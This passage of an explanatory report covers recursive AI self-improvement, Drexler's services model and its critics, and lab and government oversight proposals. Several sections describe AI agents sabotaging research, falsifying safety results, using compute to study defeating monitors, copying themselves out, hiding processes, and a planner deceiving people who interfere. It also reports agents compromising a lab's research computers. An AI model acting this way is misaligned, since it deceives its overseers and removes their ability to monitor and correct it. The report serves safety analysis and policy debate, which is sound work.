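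If it does, the important deadline is the release of an application. A company that releases a new version of its translation service every month can easily wait two days for a verdict on the parts it uses. Research tools are a harder case because, in a recursive loop, the laboratory uses each new tool in the next cycle before anyone has finished reviewing it. If that tool has access to the internet or to the company's other computers, two days may be too long to wait for a verdict.

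Reviewers also need to understand what they are judging. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Its term for the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets is the "oversight gap". Automation can widen this gap because automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to review. If AI progresses faster, each decision may also have larger consequences. People who no longer do hands-on research may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors.

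Drexler treats participation as a role people can drop while they keep guidance and monitoring. But researchers learn how a system behaves largely by working on it, so if they stop participating, they may gradually become worse at guidance, which weakens his distinction between the roles.

Chan and colleagues also see ways automation could narrow the gap. If AI systems do the routine work, researchers have more time for oversight, although their employers may prefer them to spend it making AI more capable. AI systems also leave extensive logs of their work, and developers can watch an AI agent continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. Chan and colleagues do not predict which effects will be larger. They recommend that companies measure them, for instance by recording how researchers spend their time and how much companies rely on AI for high-stakes decisions.

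### Recursive improvement through people

In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argues that recursive improvement has already begun, in an early form that still depends on people. One of his examples is Theano, a software library that predates most of today's AI. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the network's errors. Researchers once worked out the formulas for this by hand for each family of models, which was slow and led to mistakes. Theano and its successors automated this work, which let many more people build neural networks.

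Drexler sees similar changes in many parts of AI research at once. Better methods of choosing hyperparameters, for example, often need about a tenth of the computing power needed to try combinations systematically. Other tools search for network designs or write efficient code for the chips that run models. Many of these tools are AI systems that benefit from the research they speed up.

He calls the present feedback "human-mediated". Researchers connect the tools to each other and increasingly organise them into automated workflows. In the 2019 report's terms, these researchers are still participants. The progress he describes is good evidence that recursive improvement can happen without a self-modifying agent, but it cannot show whether people could control research through guidance and monitoring alone.

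Drexler expects the human share of the work to shrink. He writes that comprehensive automation of research tasks is now "a question of timelines, not outcomes". He adds that removing one bottleneck brings only gradual change, while removing all of them would be revolutionary. Human review is one of these bottlenecks, and waiting for reviewers takes up a growing share of each cycle as tools speed up everything else.

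His follow-up, *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, argues that when AI automates AI development, the question changes from what developers can build to what they should build first. Guidance would then matter more than it does today, when technical difficulty rules out many options. A laboratory that could build either a better monitoring tool or a faster research system next month would have to choose between them, and its choice would affect how well people could follow the research afterward.

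## The objection that integrated systems which learn in use will win

If a rival could build a single system that did better work than separate, fixed services and kept learning on the job, customers would buy it, and developers who kept to the separation principle would lose business. Richard Ngo made this objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), within days of the publication of Drexler's report. Two other writers on AI safety, Rohin Shah and Wei Dai, argued about it online, and Drexler answered part of it in emails to Shah.

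Ngo accepted much of Drexler's forecast. He expected services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything. For instance, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do. But he doubted that services would stay ahead. He argued that less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent, but that the more powerful a service is, "the harder it is to ensure it's individually safe".

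The aircraft wing service illustrates the dilemma. Engineers can easily test a component that only scores wings against a specification, but a manufacturer would need dozens of such components and some way to coordinate them. A single service that could handle everything from designing aircraft to selling them would avoid that coordination, but it would need knowledge of markets, regulators and customers, and would be about as hard to test as a general agent. Drexler's proposal depends on services that are small enough to test and large enough to compete, and Ngo doubted that this was possible for the most demanding work.

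### Work that does not divide neatly

Ngo used the essay he was writing as an example. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and which changed as he wrote. He could not see how to divide the job of understanding an idea among several services, or how a service that understood it would pass that understanding to another that wrote essays.

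Ngo objected to requiring that people specify the parts of an AI system, or even understand them, though not to systems having parts. In end-to-end training, developers train a whole system on its final results and let it find its own intermediate steps. Ngo noted that this was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks, and he thought this was because people don't know the best intermediate steps. Drexler's model needs each service to have a known task. Ngo pointed out that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would too.

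Drexler replies that complex work divides naturally. A chemical company needs chemists, engineers, accountants and people who deal with customers. The chemists' work has little to do with the accountants', and a manager can coordinate them while knowing only a little of what each group knows. A single system that did all this would have to reproduce these divisions internally, where nobody could see them. Drexler told Shah that direct links between subjects such as ancient Greek and celestial mechanics are probably sparse by nature, regardless of the limits of human minds.

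Drexler also cites a translation network from 2017, in which one component sends fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks. The small networks specialised during training, although nobody had given them different jobs. This is good evidence that division of labour is useful even inside one system. But it supports Ngo almost as well, because the divisions came from training rather than from human design. Drexler calls the specialities "peculiar", and an engineer could hardly have written a specification for one.

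Drexler also argues from rare events. A driving system that learned only on roads would seldom see a child chase a ball, which is common in playgrounds, so the car would be safer with a component that had learned about children elsewhere. This is a good reason to train on more than roads, but a single model that learned from both roads and playgrounds would have the same advantage.

Shah agreed with the critics about performance. He thought that for any particular task, an opaque, well-integrated system would eventually beat a transparent collection of services, given enough data, computing power and model size. He conceded that the collection would cope better with situations unlike those in training. Two years later, he said that at any given time structured systems do the most complex tasks, because nobody yet has the resources to train an integrated system to do them better. As resources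 grow, he said, integrated systems take over those tasks, and people find harder ones for structured systems to do.

Another participant suggested an intermediate design in which a translator, a keyboard corrector and several text classifiers could all use the same language model, and each could send its errors back to improve it. Shah broadly agreed, but warned that the shared model would become increasingly hard to interpret. AI has since moved towards shared models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, criticises it for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

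### New tasks without retraining

People use most of the same mental abilities for everything they do. Ngo argued that if many services need similar abilities, it would probably be cheaper to put them in one system. It would be cheaper still if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as a person does, because developers would not have to keep retraining it. Ngo thought such a system would be the kind of general agent that people already worried about, and no longer a service in Drexler's sense. Shah agreed that the ability to learn new tasks quickly was important. He did not understand how people become competent in an unfamiliar field so quickly, and he suspected that the classic fears about AI agents were really about systems that could do the same.

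Drexler proposes handling new tasks by developing new services. He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region. Software represents an incoming task as a list of numbers that gives its position in the space, then sends the task to the nearest suitable service. If no service covers that position, a development service trains one. For a very unusual task, a slower and more expensive research system might have to look for a new design. To the customer, all this would look like a single system that could do anything, though sometimes after a delay.

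Matching a task to an existing service can be very fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million entries in milliseconds. Training a new service takes longer, and the cost is hard to justify for a rare task. Suppose a specialised service costs $10,000 to develop and $1 per job, while a general system that can learn the job from a page of instructions costs $3 per job. The specialised service becomes cheaper only after 5,000 jobs. Drexler's arrangement therefore suits work that many customers repeat, but much office work consists of small jobs that will never be repeated in quite the same way.

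### Joining services into an agent

The services also have to be combined, which Ngo expected to require a broad understanding of the world. He worried about an "overseer" service trained to direct the others. To carry out complicated plans, it might have to work towards a goal for months or years, and it could use all the other services to do so. Shah replied that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. The two agreed that the dispute then came back to whether the work could be divided.

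Dai asked why anyone would bother to keep the services apart. Once good services existed, somebody could build an agent by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and giving the pair access to the internet so that they could use other services as needed.

Drexler hopes for a period in which people can use very capable services to prepare defences against dangerous agents. There may be no such period if services are easy to join together. Drexler writes that AGI is widely thought to require conceptual breakthroughs, but Dai found no convincing argument that connecting a planner to an executor would require one. He also rejected the idea that nobody would want to connect them, since a chance to take over the world before the defences were ready would strongly motivate some people.

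Shah first answered that the parts would still be bounded. The planner might think for an hour and then stop, and the executor would only carry out the next step. He argued that even though the pair could do almost anything, it would not seek power or try to preserve itself. Dai replied that an hour is long enough to write a dangerous plan. If someone asked for a cure for cancer, the plan might include deceiving anyone likely to interfere.

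Shah conceded that the dangerous aims would be in the plan, even if the planner had none of its own. He still thought this was easier to deal with, since a person or another system could read the plan before anyone acted on it, whereas a self-modifying agent would hide its plans and resist correction. But Dai pointed out that somebody in a hurry would remove the part that makes plans readable to people and train the planner to write directly for the machine that carries them out. Shah agreed that Drexler's arguments on this question were not strong enough to convince everyone.

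Dai's objection looks stronger now than it did in 2019. Developers routinely turn a language model into an agent by adding scaffolding, which is close to what he described. But the agent does not have to modify itself, because engineers can freeze the planner, the executor and the connections between them, then test the whole system before release. Dai's argument therefore weakens Drexler's hope for a long period without general agents more than it weakens the case for products that stay fixed after release.

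### Tools, agents and better thinking

An older version of the argument from competition concerns "tool AI", meaning systems that only give people information. Google Maps, the usual example, calculates a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat such tools in two ways.

His economic argument is that people want things done and accept advice only as a substitute. A traveller, for example, would rather not have to drive at all than get excellent directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a more recent page on the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies are building agents because users want them and because it makes business sense.

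Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose to only give advice. It can also choose actions that improve its own thinking, such as deciding which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, or what to look up.

A system can benefit greatly from choosing its own data. Suppose it has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, and each example shows whether one point is above or below the threshold. With random examples, it needs roughly 1/ε to locate the threshold to within ε. If it can choose each point, it can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an accuracy of one thousandth, that is about 10 examples instead of about 1,000. Real problems are rarely this simple, but Gwern also gives practical cases, such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional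 level by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

AlphaGo's self-play happened during training, however, and so do many of Gwern's other examples, such as choosing data, setting hyperparameters and designing networks. In this report's terms, these are part of development, and a developer can use an agent for all of them and still release a fixed product. Other examples, such as concentrating on the important parts of an input or spending more time on a hard question, happen in use but don't require any change to the weights. The main difficulty is with systems that learn by experimenting in the outside world, because they may need to act before anyone has tested them, which conflicts with keeping research contained.

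Drexler also never proposed that AI should only give advice, since he counted self-driving cars as services. Responding to Gwern's argument, Shah said that separate services can improve one another's thinking too. But he agreed with Gwern overall, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

Ngo added that agents with long-term goals would have their own reasons to improve themselves, whereas services would improve only when people told them to, and people are cautious and slow. Shah accepted that this might make agents improve faster but thought the effect was modest. He noted that people are not especially cautious about AI research now and might be equally relaxed about research on services.

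### People as the slowest step

Competition can also push people out of decisions. Ngo imagined a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI adviser's strategy, or on the way another AI carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive. It might merge its separate systems into one that makes and carries out decisions, and give it an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats.

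Gwern describes the same pressure with Amdahl's law, which also gives the fivefold limit for the laboratory that spent a fifth of its time on review. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each of a trading firm's decisions, speeding up everything else can at most double how fast the firm trades.

People can also make the decisions worse. In "advanced chess", players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that the programs suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He adds that people who rely on automation lose the skill they would need to correct it.

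Shah thought a human check could take little effort, because an AI adviser would do most of the thinking and the executive would only confirm that the result made sense, perhaps with help from other services. He compared this to using Google Maps, whose directions he nearly always followed after checking that they did not lead down a closed road. He tentatively expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped solve problems such as cancer and global poverty.

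Ngo answered that this kind of involvement made no real difference, because the AI would be doing what chief executives do now and people would be acting as a board of directors, able to stop it. Shah replied that people do have significant control over today's chief executives. But a board's control depends heavily on whether it understands what the executive is doing. A board that can only dismiss the executive can end a bad strategy after noticing it, but has little say in the next one. If people had only that power over AI development, they would be setting the direction of research only in a weak sense.

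Drexler expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves. He suggests that in an emergency they could look through a menu of excellent options and make "a quick, gut choice". This would preserve their authority, but the choice might involve very little judgment. As an exception, he says leaders may lose their positions if more powerful people stop trusting them. Competition could bring this about if shareholders replaced executives who insisted on checking everything.

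The chess example also has limits, because the argument for removing people is strongest where success is easy to measure. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, so it is easy to show that human intervention makes the play worse. But people often disagree about what a company or a research programme should try to achieve, and someone who cannot improve on an AI's predictions can still have a good reason to prefer one outcome to another. The argument is therefore weakest where the main question is what to aim for.

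### Whether a better system has to keep changing

Much of this argument combines the claim that unified systems perform better than separate services with the claim that products must learn in use to compete. Either could be true without the other. A spam filter that retrains every night changes constantly but does one narrow job, while a large language model can do thousands of jobs even if its developer keeps its weights fixed until the next version.

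Most of the evidence from 2019 concerns unification. End-to-end training may well produce better systems than combining human-designed parts, but developers can do that training before release. Although they could no longer test each specialist separately, their test results would still apply to the version in use.

A model with fixed weights can pick up new tasks to some extent, although Ngo's point about this ability seems to imply learning in use. Many language models can follow instructions and examples for a task that wasn't in their training. They lose what they gain from the examples when the task ends, unless the surrounding software saves it in notes or a database.

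A growing memory makes earlier tests less informative, as Drexler's library of wing designs does. Shah objected in 2019 that Drexler had not dealt with agents that learn or plan while in use, which an external memory can help them do. Drexler expected developers to learn from the visible failures of weaker systems. Shah later pointed out that a system planning something terrible, such as a pandemic, would not need to try and fail first, because it could read genetics textbooks until it was confident that its plan would work. Fixed weights would not prevent this, but developers can at least erase the memory and may be able to read it.

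The competitive case for continual learning depends on how much a product whose weights change in use outperforms a fixed model with a good memory. Nobody in the 2019 exchange estimated this difference, which probably varies by customer. A law firm might want a translation system that gradually learns its preferred vocabulary, and might refuse to let the developer pool its documents with other firms'. A glossary in the system's memory could provide most of the benefit. The glossary would help less if the firm wanted the system to learn a skill that nobody could write down.

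Drexler's answer for knowledge that customers do share is to train centrally and then release a new version, which causes a delay. Suppose a developer releases a new version every *T* days, and each version takes *d* days to train and test after data collection ends. The product's most recent training data is then *d* + *T*/2 days old on average. With monthly releases and ten days of training and testing, that is 25 days. This would hardly matter for translating contracts, but it could matter a lot for detecting a new kind of fraud. Developers can reduce the delay by testing faster or by testing less, and customers may find it hard to tell which they have done.

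## The objection that the danger lies in development itself

A developer could sell only fixed, well-tested products and still do dangerous work. The separation principle places most of its testing and supervision between a product and the public, but the riskiest AI systems may be those used inside the laboratory, long before customers see them.

### The laboratory as a customer

An AI system that a company uses for research is a deployed system whose customer is the laboratory. Drexler accepts this in his report, writing that an AI builder "is itself an R&D product" and saying the same of systems that do exploratory research. But he reserves close supervision for applications and counts the AI builder among the research tools, which he thinks need little supervision.

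Suppose Google's translation team had given most of its work to a coding agent. The agent would choose the training passages, write the software that scores translations, start the training run and report the test results. It would need access to the developer's code and to many chips, and its work would shape the next model's weights. The team would want to use the agent as soon as it was helpful, which might be months before anyone ran the tests that precede a public release.

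Keeping the agent's weights fixed would not help much. A system with fixed weights can still build one that differs from it, so the tenth generation may behave quite differently from the first, especially if models pick up traits from the systems that write their training data.

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) discuss, among other dangers, sabotage by an agent whose goals differ from its developer's. The agent could plant harmful knowledge or goals in the training data it writes, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report what it found when grading another model's behaviour. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking.

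An agent could also put the laboratory's computers to unauthorised use. It might use chips meant for experiments to study how to defeat its monitors, or it might copy itself to other machines. It might also tamper with the servers so that staff cannot see what is running. Clymer and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists. A rogue employee could direct agents to do the same things, so the danger does not depend entirely on the agents having aims of their own.

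Drexler's expectation that competition will remove wasteful research tools offers little protection against sabotage, because sabotage can waste almost no resources. A scoring program that overlooks one kind of error runs as fast as one that catches it. Drexler seems to have seen part of the problem, since he asks safety researchers to look for "tightly coupled configurations of R&D components" in which radically unsafe behaviour might arise unintentionally. He was writing about collections of specialised tools, but a laboratory that gives most of its research to one general model has coupled the components about as tightly as possible.

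Government testing had a similar gap. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, AISI and its American counterpart assessed models only before external release and had no way to track what companies were using internally.

### When research outruns everyone else

A laboratory could cause trouble by improving its AI systems too quickly, even if those systems never sabotaged anything. Clymer and colleagues call one form of this problem "adaptation lag". Governments need time to notice a new ability, such as helping to design weapons, and to prepare for it before it spreads. If the ability appears inside a laboratory after a few weeks of automated research, governments may learn of it too late. The laboratory's own safety staff also need time, because they must design and test new protections for each generation of systems.

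Theft also becomes more serious when the stolen model can do AI research, because the thief may have a much better model a year later without employing any researchers. A model that escaped by copying itself onto the internet could likewise become dangerous long after the escape. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that wider access could strengthen defences and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but they still recommend caution with systems that can quickly improve to the point of causing a catastrophe.

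Nobody knows how fast automated research would go. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay on AI policy, gives the example of a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, of whom 800 look for small gains in existing methods and 200 investigate new ones. Such small gains already make a given amount of computing power go about four times as far each year, which the essay writes as 400%. If the gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many automated researchers would raise the figure to 4,000%. The essay describes this as unlikely, because people may already be finding most of the gains worth having. In that case automation might only double the figure to 800%, or raise it by a fifth to 480%. According to the essay, this will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors", so outsiders might not know which of these outcomes had occurred.

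People who worry about the process also disagree about where it would lead. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a meeting in October 2026 at which computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's group had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. The members filled a spreadsheet. Some wanted society to repair its vulnerable software first, and others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems. Another condition was that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

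Conitzer thinks the members were imagining three different outcomes. In the mildest, AI becomes a much stronger version of what exists now and still acts mainly through computers. In the second, it runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow. In the most extreme, people can no longer understand what it is doing, even if it tries to explain. He compares asking for human feedback at that point to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Better cybersecurity would help considerably with the mildest outcome and hardly at all with the most extreme. A list of safeguards therefore means little unless it is tied to a particular outcome.

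### Requiring human approval

One response is to forbid AI systems to improve themselves or other AI systems without "explicit human approval and assistance". An international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, proposed this as a red line in 2024.

The word "assistance" makes the rule stricter than it may seem, because a manager who only signs off a fully automated training run has hardly assisted with it. Read literally, the rule would probably forbid the laboratory Drexler describes, in which people set objectives and watch the research without taking part. It would permit the process Google's team used to make its translation models, since people designed that process, even though Gemini wrote much of the data.

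Clymer and colleagues pointed out that the scientists had left the criteria for meaningful approval unclear. They proposed four minimum safeguards:

- Developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe, even when agents do the work. They should not rely on AI to assess the evidence for safety unless they have a compelling reason to trust it.
- They should have tools that detect any large misuse of computing power by internal agents, such as an unauthorised training run, and a plan for restricting or shutting down the agents responsible.
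- They should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from systems they use only internally.
- They should protect their critical software well enough to stop highly capable attackers and insiders from stealing it, and to stop AI systems from copying themselves out.

Understanding and detection should be in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point at which switching off a laboratory's AI agents would reduce its output more than dismissing half of its engineers and researchers.

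A second threshold, which may be higher, applies to disclosure and security. Developers reach it when agents can improve within about a year to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must be able to improve this much with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues are unsure whether anyone will ever cross this threshold. Neither threshold binds a company or triggers any action, but the researchers warned that most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare, so a company that began when the paper appeared could expect to finish in the spring of 2027 at the earliest.

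The safeguards make approval more informed, but they leave open how much protection a person's approval provides. Conitzer gives the example of a judge who is deciding whether to grant bail and sees that a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program in a familiar setting, he doubts that researchers will often overrule a superhuman AI that argues that an even more capable one is safe.

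Approval may also come to depend on checks that people did not make. The latest *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations, and that staff may struggle to verify the oversight system itself. This conflicts with the first of the four safeguards, though it is understandable given how much review automated research requires.

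Some American politicians want to ban some kinds of AI development. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The magazine *Reason* reported in November that Casar had called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Neither proposal had become law by then.

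A narrow ban would need a precise definition, which the industry does not have. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies use the term for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only for AI that does the whole job autonomously. A law based on the broad meaning would cover much ordinary work, including the use of Gemini to write training examples, while companies could easily avoid a law based on the narrow meaning by keeping one employee in the process for a trivial step. The scientists' phrase "approval and assistance" lies between the two, and a court would have to decide how much assistance was enough.

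### Keeping people as research partners

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, who wrote as researchers at Meta, object to the goal of removing people from AI research. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they argue that developers should give up that goal and build AI that is good at doing research with people, which they call "co-improvement".

Weston and Foerster treat self-improvement as a matter of degree. In ordinary training, software improves only a model's weights, and people decide everything else. More recent systems also create some of their own training data, or grade their own output and learn from the grades. In the most ambitious versions, a system redesigns its own architecture and rewrites its code. They consider this last kind to be in its infancy, but note that developers already use AI-written data and AI grading as standard methods.

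Co-improvement would involve people at every stage. A researcher and an AI system would identify a problem together, design a test for it, think of possible methods, plan and run the experiments, and analyse the failures. Weston and Foerster want developers to measure how well a system does each of these things with a human partner and then train it to do them better. They point to programming, where models improved a great deal once developers made it a target. They think collaboration has so far improved mostly as a by-product.

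They claim that this would be faster and safer than autonomous research. People made the major advances in AI, such as the network design behind today's language models, through many smaller steps and wrong turns. Because people and AI are currently good at different things, a team of both should find the next such advance sooner. The work should also be safer because people can steer it. An autonomous system might pursue a badly stated goal, such as "solving AI", without taking human needs into account.

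The claim that co-improvement will be faster is a prediction, since the paper reports no experiment comparing it with autonomous research. The claim also depends on AI remaining weaker than people at important parts of research, yet Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. If co-improvement is faster, companies will adopt it without being forced to. But if autonomous research becomes faster, a company that keeps its researchers involved will be at a disadvantage, and co-improvement will need the same enforcement as the red line.

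Drexler thought people could give up participation in research and keep guidance and monitoring. Weston and Foerster's co-improvement instead makes participation the purpose, which would at least preserve the practical knowledge that people need to judge results. But the partnership may not last. Weston and Foerster expect success to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself, and they hope that by then people will have had many chances to influence what it is like. They say much less about how people would keep their place in research once the system no longer needed them, beyond the conviction that human decisions should always remain a necessary part of it.

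Working with a human partner does not remove an AI system's opportunities for sabotage either. A researcher who designs an experiment with the system and lets it write the code still has to notice if the code is wrong.

### Automating research under supervision

OpenAI and Anthropic intend to automate much more of their research while people keep the main decisions. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It says it has already built a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

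OpenAI's case for going ahead is partly about safety. An automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. It could help secure critical infrastructure and defend it against dangerous AI agents. OpenAI also expects cheaper research to spread the benefits of advanced AI more widely.

Conitzer thinks some help from AI in alignment research is a good idea, but he objects to automating all of it. If people hand over all of the work, he argues, building the automated alignment researcher is the last piece of alignment work they do, so they have to get it right themselves. He doubts they can while they disagree about what they are preparing for. If self-improvement is going to start anyway, he would rather have some such system than none, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

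OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that the benefits of useful automation do not show that rapid self-improvement is desirable. It promises to slow or stop development when it cannot sufficiently safeguard a system. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that he strongly expects the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and that he believes broader interventions are needed in addition to OpenAI's own. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory.

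OpenAI already accepts part of the objection in its *Preparedness Framework*, which sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The April 2025 version tracks self-improvement as one of these abilities. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

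Between those levels, a model could do a large share of the laboratory's research without triggering the stricter rule for development. The framework therefore protects the laboratory better against systems that already automate the whole research cycle than against systems that are approaching that point.

OpenAI has sometimes paused or restricted its development work in response to risks it found. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research computers, it shut down the service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity, and restricted the model to more secure computers.

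In the week after that second restriction, OpenAI gave Astra-class models 59.2% less computing power in the training work it analysed. It gave other models 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI concludes that a company under new controls will move computing power to other uses internally. A rule that restricts one dangerous model may make that model safer to develop while hardly slowing the research around it.

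Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, which Anthropic thinks the evidence points to, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and this is the case where Anthropic is least certain about alignment. Models might find solutions that people have missed, or might be wise enough to stop. But the rare faults in today's models might instead grow from one generation to the next until people lose control, and people might be unable to build the tools to tell which was happening.

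Anthropic expects the human role to narrow even in the middle future. It says human review is already a bottleneck because its staff now produce so much more code with AI. It has added an automated review of every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this tool on past incidents on its website, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. The tool is a useful addition to human review, though it would have missed most of those bugs.

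Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the probability above 60% that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its essay, says he holds this view reluctantly. If he is right, the supervised arrangement that both companies describe may last only a couple of years unless they choose to keep it.

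Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way it could verify. It rejects a pause by one company alone as much less useful, because that would only change who is in front. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, which makes verification difficult, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

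Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the companies should not be automating AI research at all. He told the Associated Press, in an article Fortune carried, that fully autonomous AI research is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He worries that AI works so much faster than people that research speeds up with each part they hand over. On this view, supervised AI research is a stage on the way to unsupervised research, and success at the first makes the second easier.

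### What the law requires inside a company

The companies' conditions are mostly promises about their own decisions. OpenAI itself says developers should be legally required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

California took a step in this direction with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025. The law's main duties apply to large companies that train the most capable models. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This resembles the disclosure that Clymer and colleagues recommended. But the law lets companies automate research without anyone's permission and decide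 for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 generally excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. Once a company sells one of the most capable models in Europe, it must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Act expressly includes risks that stem from the model's development. A model that a company kept entirely for its own research might escape these duties, which depend largely on the model reaching the market. The Act therefore roughly follows the boundary that this objection criticises.

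### How a rival's choice changes the reasons

Developers often say they would prefer to slow down, but that somebody else would then go ahead. Conitzer uses a simple game to work out when this is a good reason not to slow down. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the developer that starts and nothing to the other. It also causes an expected harm of *r*, which both suffer equally.

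Suppose first that the harms add up, so that two projects are twice as dangerous as one. A developer that starts gains 1 and adds *r* to its own losses, whatever its rival does. If *r* is 3/4, starting always leaves it 1/4 better off, so both developers start. Each ends up with 1 − 3/2, or −1/2, although each would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both are worse off. It arises whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1. If *r* is smaller, such as 1/4, both start and both benefit, and if it is larger, such as 3/2, a developer loses by starting even if its rival has started.

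The answer changes if a second project adds no danger, perhaps because recursive self-improvement is either disastrous or safe no matter who does it. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is flammable, one candle will burn all of it down. With *r* at 3/2, a developer's results are as follows.

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
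|---|---|---|
| **Developer starts** | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| **Developer holds back** | −3/2 | 0 |

If the rival holds back, the developer should hold back too, since 0 is better than −1/2. If the rival starts, the developer should also start, because it will suffer the harm either way and starting at least brings the benefit. It is therefore stable for both to start or for both to hold back, although everyone prefers that nobody starts.

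A developer that does not know what its rival will do has to estimate. Let *q* be the probability that the rival starts. Starting gives the developer 1 − *r* in either case, and holding back gives it −*rq* on average, so it does better by starting if

*q* > 1 − 1/*r*

When *r* is 3/2, a developer should start if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. When *r* is 10, it would need to be more than 90% sure. A greater danger makes it easier to hold back, but a developer will still start if it is nearly certain that its rival will.

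Trust is more useful in the flammable house than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer does better by starting even when it knows that its rival has stopped, so an agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house, reliable evidence that the rival has stopped is enough. Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably do so therefore makes sense in the flammable house but would be hard to keep in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a statement that Clark reported, about 1,337 employees of the major Western laboratories asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. A government could help in either game, by imposing penalties in the Prisoner's Dilemma or by making promises believable in the flammable house.

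Conitzer finds it odd that anyone in such a house would light candles at all, and his best explanation is habit. The neighbours had always used small candles that gave off little heat, and when one day the shops had only large ones, each still expected the other to keep lighting candles. He suspects that AI developers are in a similar position, since they are used to everyone pressing ahead with weaker systems.

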